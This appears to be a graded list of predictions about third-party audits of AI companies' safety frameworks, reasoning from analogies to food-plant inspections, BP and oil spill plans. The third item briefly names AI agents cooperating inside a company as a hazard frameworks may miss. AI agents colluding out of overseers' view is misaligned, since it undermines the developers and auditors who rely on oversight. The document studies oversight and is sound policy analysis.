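1. Counts of catastrophes won't show whether the audits work. The evidence is very strong, because this follows from how rare such events are.

2. Adherence audits will pass inadequate frameworks. The evidence is strong. Inspectors who visited meat plants every day often missed bad plans, and similar failures occurred at BP and in South Wales. Illinois' audit is also mainly about adherence.

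3. When experts review the frameworks themselves, incomplete hazard analyses will be the most common fault. The evidence is moderate. This was the most common fault at the 47 meat plants, but those plants weren't typical. Most AI developers also scored near zero on looking for unknown risks. In seafood plans, however, inspectors found bad critical limits more often than missing hazards, perhaps because an FDA guide listed the hazards for them. AI laws also name the main dangers, so frameworks will probably cover weapons and cyberattacks and leave out less obvious hazards, such as agents cooperating inside the company.

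4. Later audits will find many of the same problems again. The evidence is moderate. Repeat violations were common at the problem meat plants GAO examined, and BP's auditors kept finding overdue work. Illinois developers will have to publish a summary of each audit, which might embarrass them into fixing problems faster.

5. Auditors will be unable to judge some commitments. The evidence is moderate. Homewood and colleagues expect this where a framework is vague, and access will be a problem too. Under OpenAI's terms, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. In about half of seafood inspections, the plant wasn't even making the product the inspector had come to check.

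6. Frameworks will become more alike. The evidence is weak, and comes mainly from the nearly identical spill plans of five oil companies. Copying could improve the frameworks if developers borrow each other's best commitments, but they could just as easily borrow the vaguest.

7. Auditors whom developers pay will report fewer serious problems than other reviewers. The evidence is weak, because AIB and Nestlé audited the peanut plants years apart. Anthropic may soon allow a better comparison. It is paying Accenture to evaluate it and discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. If both examined the same safeguards in the same months, a large difference in what they reported would be hard to blame on changes at the company.
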